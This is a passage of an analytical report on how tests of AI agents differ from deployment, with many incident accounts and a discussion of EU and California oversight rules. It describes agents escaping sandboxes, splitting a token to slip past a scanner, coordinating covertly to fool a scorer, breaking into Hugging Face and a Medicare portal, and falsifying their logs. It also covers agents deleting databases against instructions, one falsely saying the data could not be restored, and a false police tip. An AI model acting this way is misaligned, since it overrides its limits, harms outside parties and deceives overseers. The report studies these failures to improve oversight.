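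These checks probably have to come from outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. It also describes how agents that can handle each step on its own fail over many steps, by losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job complete, or drifting from the goal without any obvious error. If an agent keeps building on a decision it has misremembered, its failure rate rises during the run, and even Ord's model is then too optimistic. The survey leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs.

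A longer run also gives an agent more chances to do harm, however likely it is to succeed. An agent with a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action each hour has about a 4.7% chance of taking at least one in 48 hours. People who extrapolate from short tests to long runs will therefore overestimate the agent's ability and underestimate its risk. Good outside checks can prevent much of the loss of ability, but they may miss a harmful action on the way to a correct result.

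### Users who change their minds

METR decides in advance what counts as success for its tests. At work, as Lee points out, the task is sometimes unclear, goals change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. If the developer's manager decides at 8 p.m. that one large customer must keep the old payment library, the agent that started at 6 p.m. will carry on and finish the wrong job.

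METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judge the whole result than when software scores it. METR also lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes. Witkin argues from this list in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. That seems too strong, because agents have also got better at real work as their time horizons have grown.

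The best evidence of that comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which measures how often agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor model training, 35% of requests to launch training, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models.

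OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

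A single half-life fits these results poorly. A 46% success rate on three-hour tasks implies a half-life of about 2.7 hours, which would mean 21% success at six hours, compared with OpenAI's 35%. Agents also do worse on short tasks than that half-life predicts. They should reach 80% success on 52-minute tasks, but Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Because some short requests are harder for agents than some long ones, an organisation would do better to choose unattended jobs by type than by length.

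Naam finds that extrapolations from benchmarks exceed real performance at 80% success by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement, because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, agents at OpenAI would still fall short of the extrapolation by a factor of about three.

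Models also fall short on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Tests overstate ability, quite possibly by a lot, because users' goals in deployment can be unclear and can change. This has a smaller effect on risk. For example, an agent that doesn't know its user has changed her mind may delete something she has just decided to keep.

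### Real permissions and data

A deployed agent has access to real passwords and colleagues' files, and often to the internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the most detailed account of problems that a developer's tests missed and internal use revealed. It describes an unreleased model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored its actions.

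In one case, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness and got out. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, and a 30-minute test might have ended before this model did anything different.

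OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. An evaluator who resets a simulated website after each run would not see this kind of consequence.

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the computer that scored the answers. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the full token never passed through the scanner. It told its user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A check on single actions has trouble catching such a sequence, because programs often split and join text for innocent reasons.

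OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use because of incidents like these, and made four changes before restoring limited access. It wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models tended to lose them during long runs. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

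To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But one missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objected that most of the changes catch attempts to break the rules without removing the model's reason to make them. He doubts that a model that works around a scanner has simply forgotten an instruction, and he expects more capable models to find routes that nobody has thought to monitor. The rerun doesn't resolve this objection because it covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI had better evidence from the several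 weeks after it restored access, when it saw no serious circumvention, though use was limited to its own staff.

Tests that don't give an AI system access to real systems therefore understate its risk. They may also understate its ability, since an agent with an internet connection and a company's files has resources that a sealed test environment lacks.

### A simulated shop and real ones

Business simulations are meant to make tests longer and more realistic without risking anything valuable. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The models ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

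Every model also had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, then went off on tangents and rarely recovered. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The collapses did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so more memory would probably not have prevented them.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, which Anthropic described in *Project Vend* (2025). The shop lost money. The agent let employees talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. At one point it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

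The simulation showed the risk of strange breakdowns but not of losses to persuasive customers, because it used a formula to calculate sales from prices and no customer could talk the agent into a discount. The comparison isn't exact, since the models differed and Anthropic ran only one real shop, but the simulated results were clearly better than such an agent would achieve with real people.

In the second phase of Project Vend, newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and by December 2025 they had largely stopped making weekly losses. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to better tools and to procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff still found ways to mislead it, and one nearly drew it into a contract for the future delivery of onions, which is illegal in the US. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded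 a version in their newsroom to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

### Hostile inputs

The reporters were playing, but an agent that reads email and web pages will also meet people who want to rob its owner. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the agent will read, such as a line in an invoice that asks for a copy of the customer list. A language model receives its user's request and the invoice as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction instead of the request. OpenAI's model did something similar when it followed the contest's instructions over its user's, although nobody had meant those instructions as an attack.

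Evaluators test for such attacks, but an average failure rate is less informative when an attacker is searching for failures. About 7% of Apollo Research's artificial attacks still got past the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode after Anthropic had strengthened it. An attacker making ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93^10). Real attempts are not independent, which can help the attacker, who can drop what fails and repeat what works against thousands of agents running on the same model.

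Evaluators can test only the attacks they have thought of, while attackers can keep inventing new ones for as long as the product is on sale. Tests therefore understate the risk from hostile inputs. They also overstate ability a little, because a deployed agent that has to be suspicious of every invoice will sometimes refuse a genuine one.

### A million runs a day

Suppose evaluators make 3,000 test runs and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At 95% confidence, the evaluators can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. If customers start a million runs a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 1,000 serious failures daily. To rule out rates above one failure a day with the same confidence, the evaluators would need about 3 million test runs without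 a failure.

The 1,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the work customers will give the agent. If the evaluators wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one 100 times, they know a great deal about those 30 situations, but the upper limit on the failure rate in new situations is closer to 3 in 30, or one in ten.

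Ability is much easier to measure than the rate of rare failures. After 1,000 independent runs, evaluators know a success rate of 50% to within about 3 percentage points. The large number of runs in deployment is therefore little reason to think that tests overstate ability, but it means they can badly understate risk. Individual customers may not notice that risk either, because at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a company that makes 100 runs a day would have only about one serious failure every ten days.

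### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators also need the model to behave in tests as it would at work, but models increasingly recognise tests. In November 2026, OpenAI published a safety report, or system card, for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), which quotes the report, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. The new model may behave better, or it may recognise more of the simulations, and the score alone can't separate these explanations.

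Some invented figures show how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluations but only 5% of real runs, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.2%, while the rate in deployment will be 0.95%, almost five times as high.

A model's awareness that it was being tested has already made one outside assessment uninformative. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reports that Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of the model. However, the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Developers can count such remarks, but the count misses cases where a model reaches the same conclusion without writing it down.

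A model that recognises a test can also inflate its ability score by finding the answer key, which real work usually doesn't have. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. After a long search, the model guessed that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, then found the encrypted answers on the internet and decrypted them.

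This effect usually makes tests understate risk, but it can also make them overstate it. A model that treats an obviously fictional scenario as a game may break rules it would follow if a real person's money were involved. Models can also mistake reality for a test. In several 2026 security tests, agents attacked real companies' systems after evaluators had told them everything was simulated.

### Tests made from real work

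One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers took past conversations between users and ChatGPT, removed identifying details and the last reply, and had a new model write that reply instead. This let them measure how often the new model misbehaved before releasing it. Because the conversations were real, the models voiced suspicions of a test much less often than they did in scenarios that researchers had written.

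This is harder to do with agents. Recorded text can be reused unchanged, but if a new model opens a different file or sends a different email, the evaluators need a copy of the company's systems to find out what would have happened next. OpenAI had this problem when it reran the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. It could not reconstruct every environment perfectly, and the model sometimes acted differently the second time just by chance.

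OpenAI found that when the model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in later use. Evaluators need results like this, which link test scores to later behaviour. But such tests come from failures that somebody noticed. If a model hid a mistake well enough that no user complained and no monitor flagged it, nobody will have turned that mistake into a test.

Developers increasingly train agents with step-by-step scores for making progress, and evaluators use similar scores to judge them. Chen and colleagues also worry that if both sets of scores rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, the agent will learn to score well by that idea and evaluators will mistake this for improvement. A developer that trains on incident reports should therefore keep some of them back for testing.

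### What deployment has and tests lack

In some ways, agents can succeed more easily in deployment than in tests. When an agent in one of METR's tests misunderstands a task, it fails. At work, a user can tell it that it has opened the wrong folder, and it can carry on. Baumann and colleagues found that open-source developers corrected or rejected Claude Code's work after nearly half of their prompts, and many of those jobs presumably ended well. A deployed agent may also have notes from earlier projects and a better harness. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so an outside evaluator using a plain harness may underestimate what the model can do for a customer.

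Companies also deploy their agents with safeguards that many tests deliberately leave out, because evaluators want to know what the model does when nothing stops it. The failure rate from such a test overstates the danger of a well-defended deployment. For example, a conduct test might show that a model tries to delete a database in 1% of runs. If a permission rule or a monitor blocks 95% of these attempts, the database is lost in only 0.05% of runs, or one in 2,000.

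Deployment adds software safeguards and correction by users, but an unattended run keeps only the safeguards. A user who has gone home can't tell the agent that it has the wrong folder. Unattended runs are the use of agents most like METR's tests, except that the instructions are vaguer and the files are real.

The strongest argument for learning from deployment is that some failures will appear only there. OpenAI concludes from its July case that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that developers should therefore start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to withdraw the model. Even a limited release can reveal rare failures. If a model fails seriously in 1 run in 1,000, a first stage of 10,000 runs a day will produce about ten serious failures daily. A monitor that detects half of them will give the developer around 35 cases to study within a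 week, while the release causes a hundredth of the daily harm that a million runs a day would.

A staged release works only if the early stages resemble the later ones and the developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI's first users were its own staff, who know how models misbehave and can ask the people who built this one for help. They do not try to deceive it with forged invoices, and few of them would leave it to run a shop unsupervised. OpenAI could withdraw a model that ran on its own computers, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

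## What incident reports show about agents nobody was watching

Unlike usage data and experiments, incident reports often show who was supposed to be watching when an unattended agent did harm, and how long it took anyone to find out. The companies that test agents most heavily have published the most detailed accounts of agents going wrong, and most of those failures happened during the tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

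On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which it had paused because of a security problem. Each agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, and many of them ran for days. As is usual in such tests, it had turned off several safeguards that its customers' agents have.

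*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and records.

Many agents had an impossible task, because the weakness they were told to use could not produce the flag. While looking for another way to pass, some noticed that they shared a server for downloading software and could leave messages for one another on it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used it as a message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

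Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags directly, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted the answers. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed another model would read their records and disqualify cheats. They spent the next few days trying to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running. One agent took charge of much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Others ran experiments for the group even though this ruined their own chance of passing.

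The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly because they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined in. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

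Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack only on 20 July. By OpenAI's account, nothing the agents did to Hugging Face had triggered the alert that started its response. Agents that were still running triggered that alert on 19 July by breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

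### Warnings that staff did see

OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on the shared server in May. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises this decision.

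The agents then used the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Staff who investigated found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the route the agents had used and built a replacement. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, within hours of the restart.

This failure happened with humans on the loop. On 27 June people saw what the agents were doing and could have stopped them, but did not think it was serious enough. OpenAI says that when the leaders responsible for handling incidents dealt with the crash, they did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. Responders seem to have treated the episode as a server fault, so once they had fixed it, they had little reason to keep the agents switched off.

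OpenAI has since installed a monitor that reads agents' reasoning, and says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI designed the monitor after it knew what to look for, and somebody would still have had to act on the alert.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June, though nobody knew it yet. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then accessed non-public files through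 a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search of billions of past runs. It reported the breach to Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked that inbox once a day and often found hoaxes in it. They saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness four days later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

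OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts". The government's own defences had not caught the agent, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia also set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents.

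### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been looking for a hidden flag on a fictional company's network, and had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic had misunderstood how its testing partner, Irregular, had set up the machines, which were connected to the internet.

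In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. To do this it had to open an account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. The package was available for about an hour and fifteen systems installed it. Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the remaining run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

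Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for around three months. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything. The Python library's automatic checks had removed the package within an hour, faster than anyone detected the other intrusions, but this did not lead anyone to trace it to Anthropic.

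In August Anthropic found some records that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic's September assessment, each of the seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

### A false tip to the police

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, in which Claude had been using real websites on purpose. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police web form about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, with nobody checking each form.

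Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model made it, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police, who had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, called the delay unacceptable.

Reports differ on whether Claude broke an instruction. The Pulse of NH quotes Anthropic as saying it had forbidden Claude to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, says Claude had been told to stop before the final step. The summary may confuse two incidents, because the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a separate one in which Claude submitted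 forms to a government site instead of stopping first. If Anthropic's wording is right, the Philadelphia tip came from a gap in the instructions, and any list of forbidden actions will have such gaps.

Anthropic stopped that test and added another check. It later cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

### Two deleted databases

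Agents in ordinary companies have mostly done damage with access that somebody had given them or left unsecured. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, though he was able to restore it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test and live databases.

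In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database to a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The hosting company later recovered the data.

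Replit's agent ignored a written instruction, much as Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent did when it deleted her emails. The PocketOS agent could do so much harm because a forgotten token gave it far more access than its job required. Neither Replit's agent nor the PocketOS agent had to escape containment to act as it did.

### How long each failure went unnoticed

The table runs from the fastest detection by the organisation or person running the agent to the slowest.

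| Incident | Until the operator knew | Until the victim knew | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and PocketOS deletions | About a day at most | The operator was the victim | The user |
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days | 2 days | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 84 days | OpenAI, in a search of old runs |
| False police tip | 72 days | 81 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest of the first three incidents | Three to four months | 3 days after Anthropic, for those it could reach | Anthropic, in a search of old runs |
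| Anthropic's test in January | About seven months | After Anthropic | Anthropic, in a search of old runs |

Operators noticed quickly when an agent destroyed something of their own, but took between nine days and seven months to notice when it harmed somebody else. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, because damage to OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert. An operator that bears little of the loss has less reason to supervise, and also seems to get less information about what has gone wrong.

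The true times are probably longer than these, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. Most of the slow ones were found in a wave of searches after the Hugging Face attack. A company that has never searched its records would have nothing to report.

### What a person watching could have stopped

Someone watching live can prevent harm only if there is a visible sign of trouble and enough time to act on it. A person who saw Mythos 5 looking for money to buy a phone number would have had a long time to end the run before it published anything. Anthropic writes that a human participant would probably have realised from the effort involved that this was no longer just a test. The four Opus 4.7 runs would also have been easy to stop, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. The Medicare agent was blocked repeatedly before it got through,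 so an observer would have had some warning, although the episode seems to have taken only about an hour.

But nobody would have paid for that observer. Even if Anthropic's 141,006 test runs had averaged only an hour each, watching them all to catch the six that went badly wrong would have taken 78 people a year, at 1,800 working hours each.

A live observer could not have saved PocketOS, because nine seconds is too short to understand a deletion and interrupt it. The police tip also took effect with a single click. A person whose approval was required could have prevented both, if she had read the request. Lemkin was using Replit's agent himself, but his presence did not protect his data because the agent did not need his approval to act.

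The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents posted an average of nearly 600 messages and files an hour, many of them in a shorthand that outsiders struggled to follow. No team could have kept up with both those posts and the agents' separate records, but nobody needed to read it all. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents (the real number is not public), 4% of them would have used the message board, and a random sample of 50 records would have had an 87% chance of including at least one of these agents (1 − 0.96^50). Most of the board users' records were too long for a person to read in full, so software would have had to screen them first. And the staff who found the earlier message board in June let the evaluation continue.

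Software is a more realistic substitute for a person in most of these cases, and Anthropic tested several kinds on its first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Claude Code's classifier is deliberately not given the agent's explanations, and this result suggests that the precaution is worthwhile.

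### Persistence, recklessness and open doors

OpenAI and Anthropic both put much of the blame on persistence, meaning that an agent that can't complete its task looks for a way around the obstacle instead of giving up. OpenAI has good evidence for this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

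Persistence is also what customers want from an agent they leave running overnight, and OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to be more persistent. OpenAI later found that this training had sometimes rewarded the model for breaking out of the intended task, for example by copying the answer from a program it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI also found that the instructions and harness it gives to customers cut the rate of such break-ins by more than 99%. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it comes from preliminary experiments on one evaluation, and OpenAI's long-running model had escaped its sandbox while doing real work for staff.

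In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, since Claude had been told it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, Anthropic had tested that belief and changed its view. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

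More than one model has shown this kind of recklessness. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm real systems.

Poor containment explains how the agents in the cybersecurity tests reached their victims. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out, through a shared server that almost every sandbox could reach. But the agents in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases were supposed to use the web. Companies that buy agents to do research, fill in forms or answer customers can't prevent such incidents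 by cutting the agents off from the internet.

None of these explanations accounts for the delays. An agent's persistence doesn't explain why its operator took ten weeks to read the record. A lack of staff is at best half of the explanation, since Anthropic had failed to look but OpenAI had looked in June and misjudged what it saw. Both companies employ many people who understand how agents misbehave, but before July they had apparently not assigned enough of them to check evaluations, or made clear when an odd finding should stop an evaluation.

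### What the record leaves out

Incident reports rarely include the number of runs that caused no harm. Anthropic's July review does, and its six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which Claude might have had internet access, and in most of them it may have had none, so the rate among connected runs could be far higher. Anthropic's wider search found seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Most of those agents probably never had the chance to attack anyone, so this low rate is less reassuring than it looks. Neither figure estimates how often a company's unattended agent will do harm.

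The record also depends on what companies choose to publish. In September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It promised a framework for reporting such cases, though some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six reports of misbehaviour. These did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework has a slower track for cases that affect outsiders, which would explain the omission.

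Companies also write most of the accounts, or decide what others may examine. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they stand by their findings, but that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by the possibility that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

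An incident this large would be hard to investigate even with full access. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the reviewing agent did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

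The attacking agents had also learned to falsify their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the records contained such substitutions. All those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But after-the-fact review relies on accurate records, and the investigators could not rule out having missed more careful forgeries.

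## What rules require and what outside reviews found

Companies have mostly decided for themselves how closely to watch their agents and how much to tell outsiders when something goes wrong. Laws in some places now limit that freedom, and a few AI companies have let outside researchers examine their safeguards.

The best-known rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to notice when the system behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a button or similar control. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

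Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve a system's actions or watch it all the time. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. Approval is required only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police and border control. A company could therefore run most high-risk agents all night with a human on the loop, and perhaps with only an engineer on call.

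The duty does not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the EU gave final approval to a delay in June 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products from 2 August 2028.

### Why the EU's duty fits agents badly

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the courts. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but a coding agent that replaces a payment library overnight probably would not. Providers usually classify their own systems, and the boundaries are unclear. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts were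 unable to conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

The Act also puts most of the duty on the provider, although the customer decides whether anyone watches the system. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the customer to take. The customer must assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it if it endangers people's health, safety or rights. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the customer to carry out the measures the provider specified. If a provider supplied a stop button and recommended keeping someone beside it, a customer who left the button unattended might not be breaking the law.

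Even a willing customer would struggle to oversee agents, because they can act faster than people can follow and may direct other agents. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual emergency measures would help much. An automatic kill-switch works only if engineers can specify in advance what should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has sent a payment. Companies that build agents also need detailed information about the underlying model, but the Act does not clearly oblige the model's developer to provide it.

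A manual stop button works without a list of triggers, but someone has to be present and quick enough to press it in time. But Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider might satisfy much of it by limiting the agent in advance. For example, an agent could rank job applicants overnight but be unable to send rejections until a recruiter has read them. Whether regulators will accept such designs is uncertain, and the technical standards meant to clarify the rules were not due until late 2026.

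Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that oversight can be expensive enough to defeat the purpose of an agent, which customers buy because it can work alone. Customers therefore have a strong reason to meet any oversight duty as cheaply as they can, and the Act's vague wording allows this.

### Laws on dismissals and on AI developers

From July 2027, California employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system, according to National Law Review's *From “What Could Go Wrong?” to “No Robo Bosses”* (2026). A human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel records. If the reviewer cannot independently verify the system's output, the employer may not use the system for that purpose.

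This rule is much easier to follow than a general duty to supervise agents. Even a large employer dismisses few people compared with the thousands of actions an agent may take in one night, and a dismissal can usually wait a day.

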